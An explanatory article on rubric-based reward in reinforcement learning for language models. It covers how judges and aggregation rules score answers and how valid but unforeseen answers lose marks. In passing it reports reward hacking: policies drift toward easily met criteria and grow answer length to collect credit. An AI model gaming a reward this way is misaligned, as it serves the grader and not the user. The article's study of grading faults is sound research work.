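# Rubric-based grading in reinforcement learning and its handling of valid answers the rubric did not foresee

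## How does a rubric turn an answer into a training reward?

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring its answers and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics and programming, an ordinary program called a *verifier* can compute the score by comparing the final number with the known solution or running the code against tests. Medical advice, legal analysis and essays have no verifier, because good answers to the same question can differ in content, order and wording. Rubric-based reinforcement learning instead uses a *rubric*, a list of criteria, usually weighted, that people or models write before grading begins. A second language model, the *judge*, decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and a fixed rule combines the verdicts into one number, the reward.

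*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), traces rubric-based grading to educational measurement and sorts rubrics by how finely they divide the grading. A holistic rubric gives one overall mark. An analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, such as accuracy and clarity, and an atomic rubric reduces every criterion to a yes-or-no statement. Most of the training methods described here use atomic criteria.

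Rubrics are appealing partly because they are flexible. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, contrasts rubrics and model judges with older automatic metrics, which measured how closely an output matched one reference answer and so marked down good outputs that differed from it. A rubric allows more variation, but someone still has to decide in advance what a good answer contains, so a correct answer that the rubric's writers did not foresee can lose marks.

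### From prompt to update

Each training step starts with a prompt. The *policy*, the model being trained, answers it several times with some randomness so that the answers differ. Each answer is called a *rollout*. The judge then examines the rollouts one at a time. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), for instance, the system queries the judge once per criterion, and the judge returns a structured record with a yes-or-no field and a short justification.

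The usual way to combine the verdicts is a normalised weighted sum. Let wᵢ be the weight of criterion i, and let cᵢ be 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. The reward is then

r = Σ(wᵢ · cᵢ) / Σwᵢ

Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so rewards are comparable across prompts with long and short rubrics. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which much later work builds on, calls this rule *explicit aggregation*.

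The last step compares the rewards of all rollouts for the same prompt, which form a group. Most of these studies use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is the rollout's *group-relative advantage*, which applies equally to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the rollout. A positive advantage makes those tokens more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed a variant, Dr. GRPO, that still subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

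Because of that subtraction, a reward of 0.4 gives a rollout a negative advantage if the others in its group average 0.5, and a positive one if they average 0.2. If every rollout in the group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the prompt contributes nothing to training. The heart-focused study gives this as a reason for partial credit, because a GRPO reward should vary whenever rollouts differ in quality, and a pass-or-fail reward often doesn't.

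### A triangle and four answers

The arithmetic is easier to follow with a small problem, such as finding the area of a triangle with sides 13, 14 and 15. The area is 84. This example comes from geometry rather than medicine because anyone can check the answer.

Suppose the reference answer, the response that the rubric's writer takes as correct, uses Heron's formula. The semi-perimeter, half the perimeter, is s = 21, so the area is √(s(s − 13)(s − 14)(s − 15)) = √(21 × 8 × 7 × 6) = √7,056 = 84. A writer working from this solution might give 4 points for the answer 84, 3 for stating the semi-perimeter and 3 for applying Heron's formula.

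The model produces four rollouts. Answer A follows the reference and gets 84. Answer B drops a perpendicular of length 12 onto the side of length 14. This splits the triangle into two right-angled ones with areas 30 and 54, which add up to 84. Answer C sets up Heron's formula correctly but makes a multiplication error, gets 7,396 and reports its square root, 86. Answer D treats 13 and 14 as the legs of a right-angled triangle and reports 91.

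| Answer | States 84 (4 points) | Semi-perimeter 21 (3) | Applies Heron (3) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, by Heron | yes | yes | yes | 1.0 |
| B: correct, by the height | yes | no | no | 0.4 |
| C: Heron with a slip | no | yes | yes | 0.6 |
| D: wrong throughout | no | no | no | 0 |

The correct answer B scores below the wrong answer C, so the GRPO update favors C over B. Every verdict in the table is accurate, and B does not mention 21 or Heron. The rubric also gives credit twice for a single choice of method, since a solver has little reason to compute the semi-perimeter except to use it in Heron's formula.

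If the rubric had only one criterion, "the final answer is 84", with weight 1, the formula would return 1 for A and B and 0 for C and D, as a verifier would. Gunjal and colleagues show formally that a verifiable reward is the special case of a rubric with one criterion, which is either a match against the known answer or a run of the tests. The two method criteria help when no rollout in a group reaches 84. The one-criterion rubric would give every rollout 0, and the policy would learn nothing from that group, while the three-criterion rubric would still rank C, which is one mistake away from correct, above D.

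### Other ways to combine the verdicts

Under *implicit aggregation*, the alternative that Gunjal and colleagues tested, the judge reads the prompt, the response and the whole rubric at once and returns a single rating from 1 to 10, which the system rescales to between 0 and 1. Nobody has to set numerical weights by hand. With 16 rollouts, this method takes 16 judge calls per prompt, whereas scoring each of seven or eight criteria separately takes about 120. It is hard to predict how such a judge would rate answer B. It might notice that 84 is right and rate B highly, but *Rubrics as Rewards* instructs the judge to rate the response by how well it satisfies the rubric, and a judge that follows this instruction closely would mark B down too.

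The choice between the two rules can greatly change the trained model. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) compares them in a medical model after 200 training steps, using two versions of HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Explicit aggregation gave higher raw scores, 56.19 against 50.50 on the Hard version and 68.30 against 64.07 on the Professional version. After an adjustment for length, it gave lower scores, 3.82 against 31.94 on Hard and 44.57 against 53.45 on Professional. Answers trained under explicit aggregation had grown to about twice the length of the others. The report tentatively suggests that a sum keeps rising with each further criterion met, whereas a single overall rating stops rising once the judge no longer gives credit for more coverage.

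A weighted sum also lets credit on some criteria offset failure on others, as in answer C, where two correct steps outweigh a wrong result. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured this effect in medical consultation with a small model, Qwen3-4B. Training on a weighted sum raised the score on the benchmark's case-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. But the score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on physician-written criteria held out from training, which measure whether the response gets the decision right for the particular user. Grouping the criteria without rewording them, and giving a group credit only if the response met every criterion in it, recovered about a third of the loss. The paper's full method rewrites each group as one description and adds a failure clause, a condition that cancels the group's credit whatever else the response contains. The model trained with this method scored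 36.8 on the held-out criteria, still well below the untrained model. A language model, not clinicians, scored the responses.

Several other designs limit compensation:

- *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) puts a gate on the sum. If a response fails any criterion labelled essential, the whole reward becomes zero.
- *V-Rubrics* (2026), which concerns questions about images, lets a confirmed pitfall, a named error to avoid, wipe out the credit for everything else. It also blends the rubric score with a separate reward for the final answer.
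- *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) objects that a flat sum treats a rubric as an unordered checklist. Its method draws a graph of which criteria depend on which, and adjusts the individual scores along the graph before adding them up.

Applied to the triangle, the simpler rules give these rewards:

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Final answer only | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
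| Weighted sum, but zero unless the answer is 84 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| All three criteria must hold | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half weighted sum, half final answer | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |

Gating on the final answer scores B above C again, though B still scores below A for no good reason. Gating on every criterion gives B the same score as D. So a stricter rule helps an unexpected correct answer only if the criteria labeled essential are the ones the task requires. Those are easy to identify for a triangle problem but harder for a consultation about chest pain, which often has no final answer to blend into the reward.

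Papers differ in how they score penalties. Suppose the triangle rubric had a fourth line with weight −2 for some error. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) give 2 points for avoiding the error and divide the total by the sum of all absolute weights, so a blank page would earn 2/12, or about 0.17. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* subtracts 2 points when the error occurs, divides by the sum of the positive weights alone and limits the result to between 0 and 1, so a blank page would earn 0.

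A criterion's weight can differ from its actual influence on the reward. Some systems replace the yes-or-no verdict with a continuous score that reflects the judge's confidence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a criterion's influence is then its weight multiplied by its *reward gain*, the difference between the judge's average score on responses that meet the criterion and on responses that do not. If the judge separated right from wrong final answers by 0.9 but separated responses that used Heron's formula from those that did not by only 0.5, nominal weights of 4 and 3 would act like 3.6 and 1.5. With one judge, Mistral-7B, and true labels to calibrate on, equalising the gains to correct for this lowered the share of groups ranked entirely correctly from 75.3 to 70.3 per cent, partly because dividing by a small gain magnifies the noise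 in that criterion.

*From Structure to Validity* (2026) held the criteria and verdicts fixed, varied only the weighting and hierarchy, and found no consistent improvement in evaluation accuracy; the largest gain was 0.27 percentage points. This seems to conflict with the medical results above, but a rule that ranks existing answers well can still be a poor training target. That paper graded existing responses, whereas the medical experiments trained a policy against the rule for hundreds of steps, long enough for it to drift towards whichever criteria were easiest to meet.

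### Who writes the criteria

Experts write the most trusted rubrics. According to Chen and colleagues, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 medical dialogues in HealthBench. Few training projects can afford that, so most have a language model write the rubric, often with a reference answer to work from. In some projects, a model drafts the rubric and experts correct it.

*Rubrics as Rewards* is the standard example of the automated route. Gunjal and colleagues assembled about 20,000 medical prompts and about 20,000 science prompts. For each prompt a stronger model (GPT-4o for medicine, o3-mini for science) received the question and a reference answer, with instructions to write 7 to 20 self-contained criteria. The finished rubrics average 7.5. Every criterion carries one of four labels, which explicit aggregation converts into weights:

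| Label | Meaning | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Essential | critical facts or safety checks | 1.0 |
| Important | key reasoning, completeness or clarity | 0.7 |
| Optional | helpful style or extra depth | 0.3 |
| Pitfall | a common mistake, phrased so that avoiding it earns credit | 0.9 |

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model. It generated 16 rollouts per prompt, GPT-4o-mini judged them, and GRPO updated the policy.

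The instructions to the rubric-writing model include a caution that the reference answer is ideal but not necessarily exhaustive, though the resulting rubrics do not always reflect this. In one published sample, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis. Like the line about Heron, an essential criterion requires the response to apply a particular formula, the base deficit times body weight times 0.3.

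On HealthBench, the best version of the method improved by up to a relative 31 per cent on a judge that rated responses from 1 to 10 without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the gain was up to 7 per cent. Both figures also appear in the peer-reviewed version, which Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2026) presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations. Implicit aggregation did best overall. Rubrics written for each question did better than one generic list of criteria used for every prompt.

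Part of the 31 per cent gain may reflect GPT-4o-mini's particular grading tendencies, because it both supplied the training reward and graded the HealthBench answers. The multiple-choice test largely avoids this problem because it has an answer key, and the gain there is smaller. The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. In a separate comparison, with training on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and testing on 1,000 others, the scores were as follows.

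| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 23.9% |
| Judge comparing with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer accounts for much of the improvement over the unaided judge. Rubrics add another 0.3 to 4.2 points, and those at the upper end are the ones a model derived from a reference answer. Using a reference answer makes automatic rubrics good on average, but it is also how one author's route to a solution gets into the criteria, which is a problem for answers like B.

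Another experiment in the same paper tested the effect of removing parts of the rubrics. Rubrics with only the essential criteria scored 34.9 per cent, against 37.2 for complete ones, so including more criteria helped. Removing the category labels raised the score slightly, to 38.8. Removing the pitfalls made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suggest this may be because it is hard for a model to predict which mistakes another model will make.

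### Names for the errors

Answer B is an *unanticipated valid answer*. A qualified independent reviewer would find that it does what the task asks, but it does so in a way the rubric does not provide for. The *grader* is the whole scoring system, made up of the rubric, the judge and the rule that combines the verdicts. A *false negative* is a valid response, or a met criterion, that the grader marks as failing. A *false positive* is an invalid response, or an unmet criterion, that the grader marks as passing.

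Both terms apply to single criteria and to whole responses, and a grader can be right at one level and wrong at the other. Deciding whether a whole response with a fractional reward fails also requires a pass mark. With a pass mark of 0.5, the triangle grader judges every criterion correctly but still produces a false negative on B and a false positive on C. Its *false-negative rate*, the share of all valid responses that it rejects, is one in two.

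Published error rates often cover only verdicts on individual criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges with the majority vote of three stronger models, on responses to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. GPT-4o-mini, the judge in *Rubrics as Rewards*, agreed with the panel on 82.9 per cent of medical criteria. It passed criteria that the panel failed in 10.3 per cent of cases and failed criteria that the panel passed in 6.8 per cent. In science these rates were 19.8 and 4.4 per cent. GPT-5 stayed below 5 per cent for both kinds of disagreement. These figures are shares of all verdicts, so they do not give the share of truly met criteria that a judge misses, let alone the share of valid responses that score too low. The panel also used the same rubrics as the judges, so the comparison cannot detect valid answers that a rubric fails to credit. In the triangle example, three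 flawless judges would confirm all twelve verdicts, and B would still score 0.4.

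## How does a correct answer lose marks under a rubric?

In the triangle example, the correct answer B scored 0.4 even though the judge made no mistakes. Other correct answers lose marks because the judge misapplies a good criterion. The distinction matters because a better judge cannot repair a bad criterion, and rewriting the criterion may not help if the judge is careless. Having a careful expert grade the response by the criterion's exact words usually shows which is at fault. If the expert reaches the same wrong result as the judge, the problem is the rubric, and if the expert passes the response, the problem is the judge.

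*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) contains a case of each. In the first, a user asks for a college recommendation in which the letter p appears at least 15 times. Two grading systems wrote rubrics with the same line about the letter. One reply contains 16 p's and the other 13. Liu and Wang's own judge ran a short program to count them and got both verdicts right. The judge of a rival system, Rubric-ARM, only read the replies. It preferred the one with 13 in every run, and once concluded that only this reply met the condition. A careful count would overturn that preference, so this is a judge fault.

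In the second case, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year". One reply asks for the interest rate. The other assumes 3 per cent a year and reports $336,960.71, although the formula it quotes gives $291,271.50. The expert label marks the first reply as better. Rubric-ARM's rubric requires the response to multiply the annual amount by the number of years, but the user never mentioned an annual amount. An expert applying this requirement would have to fail the better reply too, so the fault is in the rubric. The judge found that both replies failed the requirement and then chose the one that gave an incorrect figure.

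Sometimes a criterion is too vague to determine whether an answer meets it. In *RubricCraft*, Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026) imagine a user who wants a new column on one sheet of a workbook and the other sheets left unchanged. One criterion requires that no other sheet be modified, and one attempt restyles a header on another sheet. Two careful experts could disagree about whether restyling counts as modification. When judges disagree in the same way, it looks like random error, but the vague criterion is the cause.

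### Criteria that fit only one good answer

The line about Heron's formula is a *rigid criterion*, one that demands a method, wording or format the task does not require. For a programming example, suppose a user wants Python code that reads a CSV file, a common format for tables. The reference answer uses a popular library called pandas, and the rubric's writer adds the line "uses pandas". A program that uses Python's own csv module can read the file correctly and still fail that line. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same task to illustrate a sound rubric, which checks that the code parses the file correctly and handles quoted commas but names no library.

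Few rubric writers intend to forbid other methods, but the instructions used in *V-Rubrics*, a study of questions about images, show how a rubric can do so anyway. A model, Gemini-3-Pro, receives the image, the question and a reference answer, and breaks the reference answer into short statements that a judge can check. The instructions include the same caution as those in *Rubrics as Rewards*, that the reference may not be exhaustive. But the design also calls for criteria that state the expected content explicitly, that a judge can apply without seeing the reference, and that cover intermediate facts and reasoning steps as well as the final answer. With only one worked solution available, the easiest way to meet all these requirements is to list its steps. A looser criterion such as "reasons correctly" would admit other methods but give the judge almost nothing to check. The paper's limitations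 section lists reference-answer bias as a risk.

Experts write rigid criteria too. The expert rubric for the college question requires a continuous paragraph without bullet points or lists, although the user didn't ask for that format. *Rubricon* (2026), a system for generating and refining rubrics, includes a check that catches such criteria by testing whether a response could reach the right answer by a valid alternative route and still fail the criterion.

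A rubric can also be too narrow even when each line looks reasonable. Suppose a user asks for three ways to keep a house warmer without turning up the heating. The reference answer suggests loft insulation, draught-proofing and thicker curtains, and the rubric gives one point for each. A reply that suggests draught-proofing, secondary glazing and cavity-wall insulation scores one out of three, because the rubric's writer treated three good suggestions as the only good ones. Any other idea has a weight of zero however useful it is, and the reply cannot make up the loss elsewhere because the reward formula divides by the total weight of the listed items. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) notes that an evaluator cannot apply a criterion that its rubric does not contain.

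Some indirect evidence suggests that graders give little weight to content the rubric does not list. *RubricRobustness*, by Sharma, Kenstler and Liu, altered responses to two benchmarks, HealthBench and WildBench, and regraded them. Reversing the meaning of sentences cut the scores sharply. Adding irrelevant sentences had much less effect, and it often took changes to more than 35 per cent of the sentences to lower a score by a quarter. This result is consistent with a grader that mostly ignores content outside its rubric, but the experiment does not measure how many marks a good but unlisted idea loses, because the added text was irrelevant rather than valuable.

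### Criteria built on a false premise

A correct answer can lose marks when a criterion was written for a different situation from the one in the prompt. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of part of HealthBench, includes a conversation, originally in Brazilian Portuguese, in which a user describes acute chest pain. The directly translated rubric gives 9 points for telling the user to call the Brazilian emergency numbers 191, 192 or 193. A response from Claude Opus 5.5 correctly told the Japanese user to call 119 for an ambulance, not to drive, and to consult the #7119 advice line. It scored 0.51 under the translated rubric and 0.84 under a version adapted to Japan.

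None of the 54 responses collected for the benchmark on this conversation, three from each of 18 models, met the translated criterion. Once the criterion named the Japanese emergency number, 48 of them did. The other six told the user to call an ambulance or go to an emergency department but did not state the number, so an expert who applied the criterion literally would fail them too. Whether that is fair depends on whether a good answer to a person with chest pain has to include the number, which is a medical judgment that the rubric cannot settle by itself.

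*JHealthBench-L* attributes more than a third of the problems corrected during its quality control to the original HealthBench rubrics rather than to translation. Some criteria contradicted each other, apparently because several physicians had written them without reconciling their views. One rubric awarded 7 points for advice to stop a medication and deducted 10 for the same advice, so a response that gave it lost 3 points overall, whether or not the advice was correct. Clinical rubrics also encode current guidelines and public health policies, and when a guideline changes, an answer that follows the new one can fail a criterion written for the old one.

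The reference answer itself may also be wrong. Hasanbeig and colleagues collected spreadsheets produced by models from three families and revised rubrics where the attempts revealed a problem. AI reviewers audited 19 of these revisions and judged the benchmark's reference workbook wrong in 11 cases. The sample included only tasks where the attempts had already exposed a conflict with the rubric, so it can't be used to estimate how often reference workbooks are wrong in general. Agreement among models doesn't prove the reference wrong either, since at least one revision made the rubric accept a mistake that all three models shared.

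The judge in *V-Rubrics* receives the response and a criterion but not the image, so it cannot notice when the criterion misdescribes the image. Suppose Gemini-3-Pro misreads a bar chart and writes a criterion requiring the response to state that revenue rose by 80 per cent, when the chart shows 60. A policy that reads the chart correctly will fail that criterion. An expert with the chart would spot the mistake but, if bound by the criterion's wording, would still have to mark it as unmet. About 59 per cent of the dataset's 352,938 criteria check claims about what an image shows, so the rubric writer's accuracy in reading images matters a great deal.

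### One departure, several lost points

In the cases so far, a response has lost only the points attached to each narrow or mistaken line. Some rubrics deduct far more for a single legitimate difference.

A correct answer can lose marks when a single criterion bundles several requirements. Suppose a rubric for a question about a swollen phone battery gives 6 points to a reply that identifies the battery as the problem, warns against puncturing it and recommends the manufacturer's recycling scheme. A reply that does the first two but recommends a local recycling centre instead gets nothing. If the requirements were three separate criteria worth 2 points each, it would get 4.

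Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, measured how bundling affects scores on HealthBench Professional. They split each "all of the following" criterion into parts that shared its points equally, then had the same judge regrade the same responses. Scores rose by 18.9 points on the conversations that contained such a criterion. The rise may include both credit that valid variants deserved and credit for incomplete answers. They had no clinician judgments to separate the two, and they acknowledge that a physician may have intended the criterion to be all or nothing.

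By contrast, a response earns full points on a bundle of the form "at least one of the following" by satisfying any branch. Splitting these bundles lowered scores on the affected conversations by 8.2 to 15.9 points, depending on the responses and the judge. The researchers could split 219 such criteria, and in 52 of them the response had satisfied exactly one branch. If the branches are alternative treatments and the patient needs only one, splitting them creates the closed list described above, and a sound answer drops from full marks to a fraction. So the paper's general advice to write bundled requirements as separate items seems right for requirements that must all be met, but not for alternatives.

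The effect reverses again for penalties. A deduction for "any of the following" applies in full if a response meets just one item, so a response with a single harmless item from the list loses as many marks as one with all of them. On MentalHealthBench, where 53 per cent of these either-or bundles are penalties, splitting all the bundles raised most models' scores, though by less than two points.

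An answer can still fail several separate criteria together if those criteria depend on one another. Suppose a company buys a machine for £10,000, expects it to last five years with no scrap value, and sells it after two years for £6,500. The task is to calculate the profit or loss on the sale, and the prompt does not specify how to spread the machine's cost over time. The reference answer uses the straight-line method, which writes off an equal amount each year. Another answer uses a different standard method, which writes off 40 per cent of the remaining value each year.

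| Criterion (1 point each) | Reference answer | Other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Method | straight-line | declining balance |
| Write-off in year 1 | £2,000 | £4,000 |
| Write-off in year 2 | £2,000 | £2,400 |
| Value after two years | £6,000 | £3,600 |
| Profit on the sale | £500 | £2,900 |

The second answer scores 0 out of 5 when the criteria include the reference figures. Its arithmetic is correct, and everything after the first line follows from a choice that the prompt left open. A finer rubric would make the answer lose even more points, because it would check more intermediate figures.

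*SoK* (2026), which covers the grading of open-text legal answers, proposes two rules for such chains. Alternative solutions get their own paths through the rubric, and the grader judges follow-on errors against the candidate's earlier decision. In the machine example, the second rule alone would restore four points, since all four figures are right for the chosen method, and a separate path for declining balance would restore the fifth. These rules are a design proposal without measured results, and they make grading harder because the grader must work out what each figure should be instead of looking for £6,000.

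The largest losses come from a veto like the one in *V-Rubrics*, which applies in full whatever the weight of the pitfall that triggers it. Ordinary criteria there have weights from 1 to 5 and pitfalls have weights of −1 or −2, but the reward rule does not subtract the pitfall weights.

Suppose the rubric for a chart question includes a pitfall for giving values that the chart does not print. A response estimates one bar at about 45 from the gridlines, labels the value an estimate, and reaches the right conclusion. Without the pitfall, it might earn 1 for the final answer and 0.8 on the rubric, which the paper's equal blend turns into 0.9. With the pitfall, a veto removes that 0.9 and leaves only a separate reward for correct formatting. A response with the wrong final answer and 0.4 on the rubric would get 0.2 and come out ahead. The veto has a sensible purpose, since a single invented object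 or number can ruin an otherwise plausible answer about an image. But its reliability depends on the list of pitfalls, and the paper's ablation compares ways of assigning credit without isolating the veto's effect.

Ordinary penalties can also take marks from correct answers. The translated chest-pain rubric deducts points from answers that fail to suggest taking aspirin, and one original HealthBench criterion assigned −8 points to first-aid instructions that were desirable. After *JHealthBench-L* adapted criteria to Japanese practice, penalties on the Japan-specific criteria were applied 7.1 percentage points less often to the same conversations, though the 95 per cent interval is wide, from 0.6 to 11.7 points.

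### When the judge gets it wrong

A judge can fail a response that satisfies a sound criterion. For example, a criterion might be "tells the patient to stop the tablets at least two days before the operation". If the operation is on Thursday and the response says, "Take your last tablet on Sunday evening," a careful expert would pass it. A judge that looks for an explicit instruction to stop, or that does not work out the days, may fail it. The response loses the same points as under a rigid criterion, but rewriting the rubric is not the obvious remedy, because its wording already covers the case.

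Instructions meant to keep judges strict may make this error more likely. In Liu and Wang's published judge prompt, a mandatory criterion scores 0 if the response does not provide sufficient evidence for it. The judge must not infer missing content or give the response "the benefit of the doubt". If the criterion has several material parts, all must hold. These rules help prevent the judge from rewarding answers that only hint at the right content. But recognising a paraphrase also takes a small inference, which a judge following these rules might not make.

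One version of *V-Rubrics* allows its judge only eight tokens per verdict, enough for a yes or no but not for lengthy reasoning. This may not cause more misreadings, since *JHealthBench-L* found no benefit from longer reasoning when it compared judges with verdicts that physicians had agreed on. Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.851 without a reasoning phase and 0.820 to 0.825 with one on balanced F1, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect. The same study regraded identical responses on 183 criteria whose wording had not changed, and 7.3 per cent of the verdicts differed. A rigid criterion or a false premise would produce the same wrong verdict both times, so this instability comes from the judge or from wording too vague to determine a verdict.

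A correct answer can also lose marks because a server did not respond properly and no judgment took place. In the simpler version of *V-Rubrics*, a positive criterion scores 0 if the call to the judge still fails after up to three retries, and an unresolved check of the final answer also scores 0. If the call for a pitfall check fails, the response is not penalized. *SoK* has a stricter rule for its proposed judge's quotation check, treating a failure there as a system error and never as a deduction.

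### Why judges may not look beyond the list

A capable model could often identify 119 as the right number for Japan, or a triangle's height as a valid alternative to Heron's formula for finding its area, but most systems forbid the judge to use such judgments in grading. Liu and Wang instruct their judge to return exactly one verdict per criterion, without skipping, merging, rewriting or adding criteria, or bringing in unrelated requirements or preferences of its own. The HealthBench grading prompt, which *JHealthBench-L* translated into Japanese, narrows the task further by presenting one criterion at a time, to be marked met or not met.

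The main benefit of a fixed rubric is that it holds every response to the same standard. If the judge gave a bonus for an original method in one rollout but overlooked it in the next, training would treat the difference in scores as a difference in quality. A fixed rubric also lets anyone see which criterion a response lost points on. Chen and colleagues include this kind of independent, reproducible checking in their definition of a rubric.

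Results from Dixit and Hosseini support the rule more strongly than the general argument does. They measured how well models agree on two questions, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa ranged from 0.74 to 0.88 on whether a response meets a criterion. On whether the criterion itself has a particular defect, such as being rigid or bundled, the average kappa between pairs of models was only 0.08 to 0.30, depending on the defect. So if judges could set aside criteria they considered unfair, different judges would set aside different ones, and the reward would depend heavily on which model was grading.

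The drawback is that the grader also repeats a rubric's mistakes consistently. Random misreadings affect different rollouts at different times, but a judge that strictly applies a faulty criterion marks down every response that departs from it, as happened to all 54 answers about chest pain. A more accurate judge may even remove the occasional lenient verdict that let a good answer through. Systems also differ in what they show the judge. Liu and Wang give theirs the original instruction and ask it to read each criterion in that context, so it can at least interpret an awkward criterion sensibly. The judge in *V-Rubrics* gets only the response and the criterion.

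### Answers that break the prompt's own rules

Some unusual answers should lose marks. If the triangle prompt had said "use Heron's formula", answer B would not have followed the instruction, and the deduction would be correct. Aich and colleagues likewise do not call a criterion rigid when its strictness comes from the prompt, such as a requirement for exact field names in a data file, or from instructions the user gave earlier in the conversation.

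By this standard, the college reply with 13 p's is not an unanticipated valid answer, even if its advice is sensible, and neither is the reply with 16. The user asked which college to choose, and neither reply names one. The judge's miscount was a false negative on one criterion, for a response that was not valid overall.

Requirements that a prompt implies but does not state are harder to judge. In an example from Hasanbeig and colleagues, a user asks for a column of totals in a workbook. One attempt enters formulas, which will update if the figures change, and another pastes in the correct numbers. The researchers hold that the user plainly cares about updating totals, but someone who needs the sheet only for a printed report may not. If a rubric required formulas, the pasted numbers would lose marks, and whether that counts as an error depends on what the request can reasonably be taken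 to mean. An independent reviewer does best to decide that from the request before reading the rubric, because a reviewer who reads the rubric first can easily mistake its requirements for the user's.

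## How often are valid answers marked down?

Wrongly rejected answers are hard to count because they are mixed in with many answers that deserved rejection. Suppose a grader with a fixed pass mark rejects 2,000 of 5,000 responses. Qualified reviewers draw a random 200 of the rejections and judge each one from the prompt, without seeing the rubric. They find 18 valid answers, or 9 per cent of the sample, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 5.8 to 13.8 per cent. If 9 per cent holds for all 2,000 rejections, the grader has rejected about 180 valid answers.

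The 9 per cent is the share of rejections that are mistakes. The false-negative rate is the share of all valid responses that the grader rejected, so the reviewers need to sample the acceptances too. Suppose they conclude that 2,850 of the 3,000 accepted responses are valid. Adding the 180 valid responses that the grader rejected gives 3,030, so the false-negative rate is 180/3,030, or 5.9 per cent. The interval for the rejections corresponds to a false-negative rate of 3.9 to 8.8 per cent, and uncertainty about the acceptances would widen that range.

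A developer deciding whether rejected answers are worth a second check needs the first rate. The second measures how often a good answer is penalised. The two rates can diverge widely as a policy improves, even if the grader stays the same. In this example, the grader also accepts 150 of the 1,970 invalid responses, or 7.6 per cent. The table holds both of the grader's error rates fixed and varies only how many of the 5,000 responses are valid.

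| Valid responses | Valid responses rejected | All rejections | Share of rejections that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 30 | 4,187 | 0.7% |
| 3,030 | 180 | 2,000 | 9% |
| 4,500 | 267 | 729 | 37% |

A random sample of 200 rejected answers from a weak policy would contain one or two valid ones, too few for a useful estimate. More than a third of the rejected answers from a strong policy would be valid.

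Reviewers also make errors, which matter most when few of the rejected answers are valid. If reviewers wrongly pass 3 per cent of invalid answers, five or six of the 18 rejected answers they judged valid are invalid. Correcting for this lowers the false-negative rate from 5.9 to about 4.2 per cent.

Few published studies measure how often graders mark down valid answers. Studies of rubrics mostly count faulty rubrics or wrong verdicts on individual criteria, and audits of coding benchmarks count faulty problems.

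### Rigid criteria in published rubrics

The April 2026 edition of *RIFT* (Rubric Failure Taxonomy), by Aich and colleagues, estimated how common various faults are in five collections of rubrics. Experts wrote or curated two of the collections, and language models generated the other three. The label "misaligned or rigid" covers rubrics that grade the wrong objective, assume something false about the task, or impose strict requirements that the prompt does not support. It applied to 63.2 per cent of the human-crafted rubrics and 20.0 per cent of the synthetic ones.

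These percentages are based on few rubrics. They are consistent with 12 of 19 human-crafted rubrics and 6 of 30 synthetic ones, and the combined 18 matches the number of rubrics with this label in the study's test set, which drew ten rubrics from each collection. If these counts are right, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are roughly 41 to 81 per cent for the human-crafted rubrics and 10 to 37 per cent for the synthetic ones. The difference is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

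The study describes rubrics written by human experts as sharper but sometimes too strict, and model-written ones as broad but imprecise. A vague criterion is less likely to exclude a valid answer outright, but it leaves more for the judge to decide.

Length may also matter, because one bad criterion is enough for a rubric to get the label. Rubrics in one of the expert collections averaged 1,059 words, against 68 to 145 words in the model-generated ones. If 4 per cent of all criteria were rigid and scattered at random, about 25 per cent of rubrics with 7 criteria would contain at least one, compared with about 65 per cent of rubrics with 26 criteria. Rubrics in the other expert collection averaged 88 words, so separate figures for the two expert collections would help to show whether length or authorship matters more.

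Models also disagree about which rubrics are faulty. When three language models labelled the test set, pairs of them agreed on whether a rubric was misaligned or rigid in 60 to 78 per cent of cases, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.12 and 0.55. Using a model to survey many more rubrics could therefore give a precise but wrong answer. In a later experiment, Aich and colleagues damaged clean rubrics in known ways and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault, if any. The model identified every rubric the researchers had made misaligned, but only a third of the rubrics it called misaligned had that fault, and it recognised only 18 per cent of the clean rubrics as clean.

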